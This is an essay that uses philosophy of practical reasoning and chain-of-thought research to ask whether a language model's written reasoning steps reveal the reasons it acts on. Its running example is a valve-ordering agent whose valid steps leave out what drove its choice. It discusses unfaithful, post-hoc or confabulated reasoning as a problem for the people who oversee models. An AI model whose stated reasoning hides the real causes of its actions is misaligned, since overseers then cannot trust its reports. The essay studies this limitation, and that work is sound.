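# Do a language model's reasoning steps, taken one at a time, show the reasons it acts on?

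## What would it mean for a model's written steps to be its reasons?

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. It usually reads like someone working through a problem on paper. The model notes a fact, draws a conclusion, compares some options and settles on one. Developers, researchers and users therefore read chains of thought to find out why a model did what it did. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which criticizes this practice, reports that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers in its sample explicitly treat chain of thought as a way of interpreting models.

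Many philosophers who study practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, divide a person's reasoning into single inferences, each with premises and a conclusion, and look for the person's reasons among the premises. This method is easy to apply to a chain of thought because the text already comes in steps, usually sentences. Whether the steps, taken one at a time, contain the model's reasons depends on how the model produces the text and on what "reason" means.

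### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

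Given the text "To be or not to", a model might rate "be" as the most probable continuation (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The system picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. The pick is often partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different texts.

Each token in a chain of thought depends on every token before it, in the operator's instructions, the user's question and all that the model has written so far. This matters to anyone who reads the chain step by step, because the fortieth sentence can depend on a line in the instructions as directly as on the thirty-ninth sentence. The mechanism is called attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and at each layer attention updates the vectors by mixing in information from other tokens,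 weighted by relevance. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Because attention works on the vectors rather than the printed words, it can also pass on information that the network computed earlier and that no word in the text expresses.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and got models to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the worked answer is 2 × 3 = 6 new balls, then 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It replied 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but when the example included the steps,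 it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues wrote that such text suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

Since then developers have moved the technique from the prompt into training. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Because the text feeds back into the network, writing steps down lets a model solve problems that need more operations in sequence than one pass through the network can perform. Even so, Millière and Buckner warn against a simple comparison with a person who writes out a proof. What the person writes at one step is a key part of the input to the next, but this need not be true of a reasoning model. Suppose a chain that adds 111 and 435 includes the step "511 + 30 = 541". The model may get 541 from the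 511 just before it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schrödinger's CoT* that it may also rely on an earlier mention of 511, or on the two numbers in the original question.

### An order for valves

Suppose that a company uses an agent, here a language model with software through which it can place orders, to buy parts. The agent must order 200 valves for delivery by Friday. The company, as the agent's operator, has a standing rule that allows only certified suppliers. There are three suppliers on offer. Supplier A delivers on the following Monday. Supplier B is certified and delivers on Thursday. Supplier C is uncertified, cheaper than B, and delivers on Wednesday. The agent writes:

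1. The valves are needed by Friday.
2. A is too late.
3. B delivers on Thursday.
4. B is within budget.
5. Order from B.

Every step is sound, and the conclusion follows if the task is to find a supplier that meets the deadline and the budget. But C also meets both, since it delivers a day earlier than B and costs less, so everything the agent wrote in favour of B is also true of C. Steps 1 and 2 explain why the agent passed over A, but nothing in the text explains why it chose B over C. The operator's rule would explain that choice, but so would a tendency to take the first acceptable supplier on a list, and the five steps are consistent with both explanations.

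### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

A reasoning step is valid if it follows from the steps before it. This is also called link validity, where a link is a single inference from some premises to one conclusion. A reader can check validity from the text alone, without knowing what caused the model to write the step. A valid step can also have false premises. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows the difference between validity and true premises with questions about sport. "LeBron James is a soccer player; free throws are part of basketball; so it is implausible that he shot a free throw" has a false premise, but its conclusion follows. If "soccer player" is corrected to "basketball player" and the conclusion stays the same, the premises are true but the conclusion no longer follows.

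A step is plausible to the extent that it sounds convincing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes plausibility as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human explanation, so their explanations are likely to sound right even when something else produced the answer. A convincing chain of steps is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

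Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer or action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in one of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). The same prompt warns the model against writing anything that is not part of its actual reasoning and against leaving out anything that was causally important. If the agent followed the certification rule, its reasoning about the valves falls short because it omits that rule, although no step in it is false.

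Kang and colleagues use addition to illustrate the difference between justifying an answer and causing it. Someone who adds 204 and 597 on paper needs the working, and each line both leads to the next and gives a reason to believe it. Asked to show the working for 4 + 7, the same person may recall 11 from memory and only then write that 4 + 6 is 10 and one more makes 11. This working is valid and convincing, and it justifies the answer, but it did not cause it. Conversely, a process can produce the right answer without offering any justification for it.

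People who are unaware of what drove their behaviour may unknowingly make up a story to explain it, which is called confabulation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a later version of the paper that surveyed the literature, draws a cautious analogy between confabulation and language models' written reasoning, without claiming that the models think like humans.

Written steps can still determine the final answer when the answer was known beforehand. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical mathematics student who sees the answer to an exam problem at once, writes out the derivation anyway, and hands in whatever result it gives. The student would have handed in a different answer if the derivation had led to one. The post therefore uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" only for cases in which the answer computed in advance influences the final one.

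The difference can also be described by what the answer depends on. Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning and y the answer or action, so that y = f(x, r). *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two pure cases. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, f depends only on r; in perfect skip-step reasoning, it depends only on x. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer and a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Because attention reaches the whole text, mixtures of the two are possible, and the valve order could well be one. The deadline is in step 1 and may affect the order through that step. The certification rule is in the prompt but in none of the steps, so it could affect the order through the shortcut or by influencing which suppliers the agent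 wrote about.

Some researchers use the word "faithful" differently. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be procedurally correct as well as causally coupled to the answer, so its definition includes validity. Others compare the model's chain with the correct one and count a match as faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* objects that a match cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an after-the-fact explanation. Another reason to keep validity out of the definition is that bad reasoning can be faithful. If the agent had written "Monday comes before Friday, so A is in time" and had ordered from A because of that, the text would have accurately recorded its bad reasoning.

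A step can match the process behind an action in more than one way. It may help produce the action, as a line of long addition helps produce the sum. Or it may correctly describe a computation inside the network without contributing to the action. Kang and colleagues allow for the second case when they note that a justification with no causal role could still be faithful.

### Justifying an action and acting for a reason

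A distinction like the one in the 4 + 7 case applies to actions. A reason can justify an action even if the agent took no account of it, but an agent acts on a reason only if it influences what the agent does. Philosophers often call the first kind normative reasons and the second motivating reasons. A human buyer might order from B because a friend works there. Delivery on Thursday would still justify the order, and the buyer might even cite it sincerely, but the buyer would have acted because of the friendship. A buyer who orders because they misread a delivery date acts on a reason that does not justify the order.

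For language models, the distinction needs a definition that one can apply without first settling what goes on in a mind. A reason the model acts on is a consideration that influences the action in the way its content would lead one to expect, whether or not it is a good reason. The content requirement excludes mere triggers. Suppose the company moved the deadline from Friday to the following Tuesday. If the agent treats the deadline as a reason, supplier A should come back into contention. If the word "Tuesday" only made the agent cancel the order, the deadline would influence the action without being a reason for it in this sense.

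The definition is close to Millière and Buckner's use condition on representation, which requires that altering an internal state change behaviour in an intelligible way related to what the state is supposed to represent. They do not think this is enough for representation proper, because a state that represents something must also be able to get it wrong. What counts as wrong depends on what the state is for, which a history of training might determine.

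### Whether a model can have reasons at all

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper about moral responsibility, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide language models. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself. Commitment requires states that mean something to the system itself and a capacity to take an action as one's own, and Keshet argues that language models have neither. Keshet compares them to a thermometer that displays 22°C, a reading that is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake.

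On Keshet's view, writing out steps changes nothing, because a reasoning model still produces tokens according to learned statistical patterns. When it selects among candidate solutions, it goes by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, not by "the recognition and evaluation of reasons as reasons". Keshet adds that a model may assert in one context that one ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

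Philosophers disagree widely about whether language models have beliefs. At one end of the range Millière and Buckner describe, some think it is a category error to ascribe beliefs to a model. At the other, Cappelen and Dever argue that anyone who accepts that a model answers questions has grounds to credit it with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to avoid much of the dispute. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that it is hot outside, or wanting it to be. Beliefs and desires usually count as mental states, so only a system with a mind could have them. Chalmers proposes generalized attitudes that do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Unlike Keshet's thermometer,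 the thermostat acts on its reading.

Such attitudes are useful because a list of the topics active in a system would not explain its actions. If certification is on the list, the agent might believe that supplier B is certified, or it might require every supplier to be certified. Only the requirement would keep it from ordering from C. Chalmers grants that an account of the algorithm alone might predict everything the system does. But that account would be hard for people to follow and would not explain why the system acted as it did.

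Keshet considers a functionalist reply of this kind and answers that the right causal organisation does not make a system's states meaningful to the system. That may be correct, but even if nothing has meaning for the agent, we can still ask whether the operator's rule or the price affected the order. Keshet also claims that a model's behaviour is governed by statistical correlations and not by responsiveness to reasons. This claim does bear on the functional question, and one can test it by changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the model's action changes to suit. The functional definition sets a low standard, by which a thermostat also acts on reasons. Finding a model's reasons in this sense does not show that the model understands or endorses them, or that it deserves blame for what it did.

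Chalmers's own doubts about chains of thought are more practical. He writes that chains of thought are often inaccurate about internal processes and are likely to be highly incomplete, with key attitudes missing. He would like a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the valve order, such a log would have to include whatever led the agent to choose B when C was cheaper and faster, and the agent's five steps don't include that.

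## How does the theory of practical reasoning divide reasoning into single inferences?

A human buyer placing the valve order might reason from a goal and a fact about how to reach it. The buyer intends to get the valves by Friday from a certified supplier, sees that only B can provide them, and so decides to order from B. Philosophers call this instrumental reasoning and use it as their standard example of reasoning about what to do. It divides easily into premises and a conclusion.

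### From an intention and a belief to a new intention

Kauppinen, in *Practical Reasoning* (2016), discusses an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Someone wants to make a hut habitable and knows that it won't be habitable unless they heat it, so they conclude that they must heat it. Von Wright took the premises to be the person's want and their knowledge or belief that heating is necessary.

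Many later philosophers replaced the want with an intention, because people can rationally want incompatible things and need not take the means to each of them. Many also separated a mental state from its content, since people reason from what they believe and seldom from the fact that they believe it. Kauppinen gives the example of someone who predicts that a friend, Shoshanna, will laugh at a comedy she is about to watch, because it always suits her humour. The prediction follows from "Shoshanna will watch it" and "if she watches it, she'll laugh". It would not follow if the first premise were "I believe that she will watch it", which could be true even if she goes out instead.

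Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, includes both changes in a general account. Suppose you intend to go to a conference and learn that you can't attend without registering in advance. Your intention and your new belief together cause you to form an intention to register. Broome calls the first two states premise-attitudes and the new intention the conclusion-attitude.

Causation alone does not make this reasoning. You must also be conscious of the attitudes and apply a rule to them. The rule has to take account of the kind of attitude as well as its content, because an intention to attend and a belief that you will attend can lead to different conclusions. With each attitude written as a pair, the rule for the conference case is:

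from (p; intention) and (if p then q; belief), derive (q; intention)

Here p stands for "you will attend" and q for "you will register". A person can follow such a rule without being able to state it, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state. Someone who follows a bad rule, such as inferring "p" from "q" and "if p then q", is still reasoning, though incorrectly.

Broome restricts the account to conscious reasoning. Applying it to a language model requires borrowing its structure and setting aside the question of consciousness, which Broome does not do.

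### Rules and reasons

Broome holds that reasoning is correct if it follows a correct rule, and that requirements of rationality determine which practical rules are correct. Under the means-end requirement, a rational person intends a means if they intend an end, believe that the end will fail without that means, and believe that the means depends on their intending it now. Under the enkratic requirement, a rational person intends to do something if they believe that they ought to do it and that doing it depends on their intending to.

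Neither requirement implies that the person ought to do the thing. Kauppinen describes someone who intends to get an uncle's money and believes that killing the uncle is the only way. There is something irrational about keeping that intention and belief without intending to kill, but the person can remove the conflict by giving up on the money. Philosophers who read the requirement this way call it wide-scope, because it applies to the whole combination of attitudes. If it applied only to the intention to kill, people could give themselves a reason to kill just by adopting a goal that required it.

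Critics reply that a wide-scope requirement doesn't favor one way of resolving a conflict between attitudes over another. Suppose you believe that you have conclusive reason to stop eating chocolate, but you don't intend to stop. You could rationally end the conflict by forming the intention, but not by dropping the belief merely because you lack the intention. Broome therefore added permissions that specify which attitudes a person may base on which others. For one attitude to be the basis of another, it must, roughly, cause the other in a way that is sensitive to its content.

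The means-end rule does not lead from the Friday deadline for the valves to supplier B, because C also meets the deadline and so B is not necessary. If the end is to get the valves by Friday from a certified supplier, B is the only means left and the rule leads to the order. Something must therefore be added to the agent's five steps before this rule fits them. A rule about the best means might fit the five steps as they stand, if the agent had some ground for thinking B better than C. Broome says there is no doubt a requirement about best means, but does not know how to state it accurately.

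Kauppinen calls views like Broome's rule-guidance accounts and prefers a reasons-responsiveness account, on which the point of reasoning is to respond correctly to the reasons there are. In one example, a writer receives an advance for a book. A new guitar would be great, but the family needs a car, there is not enough money for both, and family comes first, so the writer decides on the car. Each consideration moves the writer towards one option or the other, like the needle on a gauge, and the writer decides in response to all of them together.

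On this account, reasoning can be good even when it starts from a mistake. Someone who intends to drink gin and reaches for a glass they believe contains gin may be reasoning well, even if it contains petrol. Kauppinen's test is whether there would be sufficient reason for the conclusion if the beliefs used in the reasoning were true and there were sufficient reason for the intentions used in it.

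Kauppinen also objects that Broome's rules cannot handle cases where an added premise spoils a good inference. Suppose the person with the rich uncle also believes that killing for money is never permissible. Good reasoning should now lead them to give up on getting the money. But they still have every attitude listed in the means-end rule, so the rule either still permits the intention to kill or gives no guidance about what to do.

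### What counts as the conclusion

Philosophers disagree about what the conclusion of practical reasoning is. Brunero, in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, sets out three standard views. One, often attributed to Aristotle and defended today by Jonathan Dancy and others, is that the conclusion is an action. Critics object with cases of sudden paralysis. You want to read, the room is getting dark, and you decide to flip the light switch, but your arm won't move. Your reasoning seems complete even though you haven't acted. Broome concludes that reasoning can take a person only as far as an intention.

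Joseph Raz turns this argument against Broome. A weak-willed person may work out what to do and then fail to form the intention to do it. It would be odd to ask when such a person will finish reasoning, so Raz holds that practical reasoning concludes in a belief about what one has reason to do. Brunero accepts both beliefs and intentions as conclusions. In means-end reasoning, a person who is interrupted just before forming the new intention does seem to have left the reasoning unfinished.

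Wallace and Kiesewetter note in *Practical Reason* (2024) that all sides should agree that practical reason includes some capacity to change our intentions. The sides disagree about whether reasoning is what changes them, and this affects how much of an action a list of links could explain. The agent's last step, "Order from B", could express a judgement that B is the right choice or an intention to order. The action is the instruction the agent sends to the ordering software. If Raz is right, whatever turns the judgement into an order is not part of any link.

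### An argument for decomposition

The method of reading a model's reasons off its steps one at a time can be set out as an argument:

1. An agent acts on a consideration only if it is a premise in an inference that leads to the action.
2. Each such inference is a link that one can identify without the rest of the chain.
3. The written steps express the premises of these links.
4. So the premises of the links are the agent's reasons.

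The argument goes further than the theory of practical reasoning it draws on. Broome holds in *Normative requirements* (1999) that correct reasoning is governed by requirements "rather than by reasons". He adds in *Reasons* (2004) that reasoning is not particularly concerned with reasons and does not, as such, lead people to the intentions they have reason to have. He makes the same point in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a reply to Raz. An end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not create a reason to pursue it.

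These denials concern the reasons that justify an action. Decomposition needs only motivating reasons, and Broome's premises might well be among them. But an account of how a premise leads to a conclusion does not imply the extra claim in line 1, that every motivating reason is a premise.

Line 1 also uses "only if". If it is true, no reason lies outside the links, but a premise could still appear in a link and contribute nothing, as "B is within budget" might. To derive all of line 4, a defender of decomposition must add that every premise in such an inference influences the action.

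### What makes two thoughts a link

Premise 2 requires a way to tell whether a thought is inferred from another or merely follows it. Boghossian, in *What is inference?* (2012), sets practical reasoning aside and addresses this problem for beliefs. In one example, someone recalls that it rained last night and that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be an inference, the first two thoughts must do more than precede the third, or even cause it. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is much suffering in the world, although he does not infer the second thought from the first.

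Boghossian's answer is the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This would fit premise 2 well, since the taking concerns only the premises and conclusion of a single inference. Each inference could then be identified separately from the rest of the reasoning.

It is hard to say what it is to take premises to support a conclusion. Most philosophers conclude from a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 that the rule behind an inference cannot be one more of its premises. Suppose the agent believes that the valves are needed by Friday and that A delivers on Monday, and concludes that A is too late. If taking these premises to support the conclusion were a further belief that served as a premise, the agent would also need the premise "if the valves are needed by Friday and A delivers on Monday, then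 A is too late". It would then have to take all three premises to support the conclusion, which would require a fourth, and so on without end.

If the extra belief works in the background instead, Boghossian finds that it becomes hard to say what a premise is. A premise would be a belief on which the thinker bases the conclusion, while a background belief would be involved in some other way. But an account of inference should explain what it is to base a conclusion on a premise. The same problem arises for the certification rule. If the rule led the agent to choose B, it could have been an unwritten premise or a background condition, and we cannot say which without an independent test.

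Several philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees that it causes trouble for accounts of inference and proposes dropping it. McHugh and Way, in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016), argue that it demands too much, because young children and animals seem able to reason without a concept of support. It may also lead to a second regress. To infer from the butler's fingerprints on the weapon that he did it, a detective would first need a rational belief that the fingerprints support this conclusion. That belief seems to come from an earlier inference, which would require another such belief.

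In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies objects that much ordinary knowledge comes from inferences people make without reflection. Even Boghossian later grants that quick inferences like the one about the rain seem to involve no state of taking.

Defenders of the taking condition can point out that it would be strange to say "p, so q, but p doesn't support q". Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), thinks an account of inference should have to explain this oddity, and prefers that test to the condition itself. McHugh and Way reply that such a thinker is plainly irrational, which explains the oddity without requiring everyone who infers to have a belief about support. They accept the weaker idea that a person who infers treats the premises as if they supported the conclusion, which one can do without representing them as support. Quilty-Dunn and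 Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2017), try to keep a less demanding form of taking. They argue that a transition between thoughts can involve implicit taking if rules built into the architecture of the cognitive system guide it.

None of these views refutes premise 2. Even if treating or built-in rules are what matter, a link may still consist of a few premises and one conclusion. But a reader cannot identify the link from two neighbouring sentences alone, because a list of unconnected thoughts could contain the same sentences. The reader would have to know how the agent moves between thoughts, which shows in what the agent does when the thoughts are different.

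A link may also have unstated premises. In Smithies's example, someone hears a forecast of rain and immediately concludes that a friend will cancel their bike ride. The conclusion depends on knowing that the friend cancels when it rains, but the person need not think of this. For a language model, a missing premise could come from training or from a much earlier line in the prompt. So even if each link has its own small set of premises, a reader may need the rest of the chain to find them.

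### From sentences to premises

Premise 3 concerns how the written steps relate to those premises, and ordinary English already makes it uncertain. Broome notes that "I shall attend the conference" can express a belief about the future or an intention, and the sentence need not show which. Similarly, "The valves are needed by Friday" might report what the company needs or express a goal that the agent has adopted. The two would combine differently with the fact that A delivers on Monday. Broome does not claim that people must put their reasoning into sentences, so the account does not depend on premise 3.

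Even a sentence with a clear meaning may not state what the agent's conclusion is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that philosophers use "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and a reason for which a person holds it. Smithies extends the idea to action and treats inference as only one kind of basing.

On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief in an appropriate way. On doxastic accounts, it is enough to have a suitable belief that the reason is a good one. The two accounts disagree about a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer consults the cards, in which he has complete faith, and concludes from them that the client did not commit the eighth. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same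 conclusion and sees that it is sound. Yet only the cards convince him, because everyone, including the lawyer, so badly wants to have caught the killer of all eight victims that the argument alone could not convince him.

Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the cards alone determined what the lawyer believed. Either way, an account of what influenced the lawyer has to mention the cards. If he wrote down the argument, every line could be correct and sincerely meant, and a reader would still learn the wrong reason for his belief. A causal account therefore better fits the reasons an agent acts on. On that account, the agent's endorsement of a step is not enough for premise 3.

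Causal accounts have their own difficulty, the problem of deviant causal chains. A mental state can cause a person's belief or action without being the person's reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief. In Donald Davidson's well-known example about action, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but he does not let go for that reason.

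The taking condition does not remove the problem because, as Boghossian acknowledges, the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way. Some cases also involve no long detour. Smithies repeats John Turri's example of a man who believes that his lettuce has wilted. A brain malfunction makes this belief directly cause a belief about how many games a football team will win.

Davidson's climber lets go, as the content of his thought would lead one to expect, but a single match between thought and action does little to prove that he let go for that reason. To test this, one has to change the content of the thought, as with the moved deadline for the valves. If the climber believed instead that pulling a lever would get rid of the weight, he would pull it if he were acting for that reason, but he might still lose his grip if he were frightened. Experiments that change a model's written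 steps can look for the same kind of difference.

Proposed solutions to the problem bear on whether a chain of reasoning can be divided into single inferences. Kevin McCain holds that only direct causes can be bases. Suppose Sally infers q from p, and then infers t from q. On McCain's account, her belief in t depends on p but is not based on it. Likewise, if the Friday deadline affected the agent's order for the valves only through the step that ruled out A, the order would not be based on the deadline. On Marshall Swain's account, a basis for one step in a chain of reasoning can also be a basis for later steps, so the order could still be based on the deadline.

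Turri instead tests the causal relation as a whole, which must show the person's own habits of thought at work. Single links between seeing Sylvia and noticing the pain may pass that test, but the whole relation does not. If Turri is right, someone could check every link in a chain and still be wrong about whether its first premise was a reason for its conclusion.

A defender of decomposition could accept all this and test premise 3 step by step, but premise 1 would still need support. Kauppinen thinks an intention for an end can guide instrumental reasoning from the background without being one of its premises. Smithies thinks a child can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, without making any inference.

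## Which reasons work across several steps?

According to premise 1 of the argument for decomposition, an agent acts on a consideration only if that consideration is a premise in an inference that leads to the action. A cross-step reason would be a counterexample, because it influences which steps an agent takes, or how much they count, without being a premise in any single inference.

Philosophers have described several things that might fit this definition, often while working on other problems. For each one, a defender of decomposition can reply in much the same way that it is an unstated premise, and that a full record of the reasoning would include it in every step it affects. This reply works better for some of them than for others.

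### An end in the background

Kauppinen describes someone who is going to Paris in two weeks. Ryanair is the cheapest way to get there, but the traveller thinks it rips off careless customers. They have to book now, so they choose Aer Lingus, the cheapest and most convenient of the other options.

On Broome's account, the intention to go to Paris supplies the first premise. Kauppinen drops that premise. The traveller may say "I'm going to Paris", but only to focus on the topic. The intention starts the reasoning and makes the traveller treat the fact that a flight would get them to Paris as a reason to take it. The reason is stronger the more the flight helps. Kauppinen points out that Aristotle's examples of practical reasoning also lack a premise for the desire or intention.

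In the valve order, the agent's goal is to get 200 valves from a certified supplier by Friday. That goal would explain why the agent looked at delivery dates and why it counted late delivery against supplier A. A record of the links between steps would contain "the valves are needed by Friday", "A delivers on Monday" and "A is too late". Someone with no interest in buying valves could draw the same conclusion from the same two facts.

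Broome can answer that "the valves will arrive by Friday" enters the reasoning marked as an intention. Kauppinen worries that such markers blur the distinction between an attitude and its content, and holds that facts about the options, rather than marked contents, favour an action. Both accounts lead to B at the last step of the valve order, so the disagreement makes little practical difference there.

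It is harder to add a premise that explains the choice of what to consider. Kauppinen attributes that choice largely to automatic processes that bring relevant considerations to mind. A defender could add the premise "to meet the deadline, I need to know the delivery dates", but something would have to bring that premise to mind too.

### Plans that keep options out

An agent with limited time can't weigh everything it might do. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines a design for such an agent, in which its existing plans limit what it deliberates about. One component generates ways to carry out those plans, and another generates options when circumstances change. A compatibility filter then compares each option with the agent's plans. In deliberation, the agent weighs only the options that pass the filter and forms new intentions.

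For example, someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash. The filter would remove that option but leave paying by card. The filter is only useful if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it may be imperfect. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

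Plans also have to be stable. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman thinks a person needs a special reason to give up a plan once they have adopted it. The 1988 design handles this with an override mechanism, which lists the conditions under which an incompatible option can reopen a plan. If an option fails the filter and meets none of these conditions, the agent never deliberates about it, even if deliberation would have led the agent to change its plan. An outside observer may be able to work out that the plan would have changed.

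Suppose the agent ordering valves has adopted the company's rule as a plan to buy only from certified suppliers. The plan would then rule out C before the agent compares any prices. That would fit the agent's text, which rejects A in step 2 but never mentions C. A record of the links would show how the agent chose from the options it considered, but not how it came to consider only those.

### Rules that exclude reasons

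The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different account of what rules do. A first-order reason counts for or against an action. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some first-order reason. An exclusionary reason, in Raz's terms, is a second-order reason not to act for certain first-order reasons. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) explains that Raz understands some obligations as "protected reasons", which combine a first-order reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that protects it.

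The supplier rule fits this description. It gives the agent a reason to buy from certified suppliers and a reason not to act on the lower prices of others. A large enough discount from C, an uncertified supplier, would outweigh even a very strong reason against buying from it, but no discount would be enough if the rule excludes price as a reason to buy from uncertified suppliers.

Philosophers disagree about what exclusionary reasons exclude. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes three models:

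- On the motivational model, the agent may think about the excluded reasons but should not act on them. Raz says that this is the only model he accepts.
- On the consideration model, which some critics attribute to Raz, the agent should not even think about them.
- On the reconsideration model, the agent should not reopen the question of what they support. Hatzistavrou finds this model in Raz's account of decisions.

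Suppose someone has rightly decided to go on holiday to Santorini. On the consideration model, they should not think about the sandy beaches of Chalkidiki. On the reconsideration model, they can think idly about Chalkidiki's attractions as long as they do not seriously reopen the decision. Hatzistavrou thinks that valid decisions, good personal rules and legitimate orders all exclude both reconsidering the matter and acting on certain conflicting reasons.

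The defender's reply works well for the supplier rule, because "The company allows only certified suppliers; C is uncertified; so C is not an option" is an ordinary link in a chain of reasoning. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. This gives the defender little further help, because the claim concerns objective norms of practical reasoning. An agent might still use a rule to exclude reasons, even if good reasoning never requires it.

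One problem with writing the rule in is that it adds a step about C, whereas a filter saves effort because the agent doesn't deliberate about C at all. A reader can also supply the missing premise only by finding the rule in the operator's instructions and checking that it made a difference. Writing the rule in therefore defends the theory that reasons are premises, but not the method of finding them by reading the steps.

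### Conditions that change what counts as a reason

Some facts affect a decision by changing the force of other facts. This idea is central to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons. As Tsu describes it in *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* (2018), a feature that is a moral reason in one context may be no reason in another, or even an opposite reason. For example, lying usually counts against an action, but perhaps not in the board game Diplomacy, where lying is part of the play.

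In Dancy's terms, a favourer is a fact that counts for an action. An enabler allows another fact to be a reason, and a disabler prevents it from being one. Intensifiers strengthen a reason, and attenuators weaken it. In the 3:AM interview *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy says that an enabler can allow some feature of an action to make it wrong without itself counting against the action. A fact's role is not always clear. Kauppinen allows that Ryanair's greed might be a reason against flying with it or might only weaken the reason provided by its low price.

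In the valve order, "B delivers on Thursday" supports choosing B only to the extent that B keeps to its delivery dates. If B's orders usually arrived three days late, the promised date would be a weak reason to choose B. Reliability affects how much each supplier's promised date counts, but doesn't itself favour any supplier. A record of the links would list the dates but omit reliability.

The supplier rule could also be a disabler, in which case C's low price is no reason to buy from C. On Raz's account, the price is still a reason to buy from C, but the agent must not act on it. An agent following Raz's kind of rule could tell the company, without contradicting itself, that C's price is a reason to get C certified.

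A defender of decomposition can include the condition in the reason, so that the premise becomes "B promises delivery on Thursday and keeps its promises". Crisp supports this approach in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) by comparing justification with explanation. A full explanation of a fire mentions the oxygen as well as the match, and a full reason could likewise include the conditions it depends on. Crisp also thinks that some reasons hardly seem to depend on context. For instance, if an action causes suffering to a non-rational being, that always seems to count against it.

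This works for any condition that one can name, but there is no obvious end to the conditions. Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, examines a well-known case in which you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and hurry off. You have good reason to believe that he stole the book. Many philosophers think that if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, what you saw is no longer a reason to believe this. Schroeder adds a third identical sibling, Tam, which makes it even worse to conclude that Tom was the thief. Your reason in the case with only Tim must therefore have been weaker but not gone.

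Schroeder argues that a reason's weight depends on whether anything weakens it. "Nothing weakens this reason" is a general claim, like "all swans are white", so no list of particular facts can guarantee that it is true. Schroeder therefore considers holism "interesting and important, but not deep". A defender can accept this and add the claim to the link as a premise, but this would not show which of the many possible weakening facts the agent would have responded to.

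### Presuppositions

A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red and concludes that a substance is an acid takes for granted that the test is valid. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, argues that no one can state all such assumptions as premises. Frege, by contrast, required that a proof declare every proposition it uses without proof, and Grice held that an ideal version of a person's argument would include the premises they left unstated.

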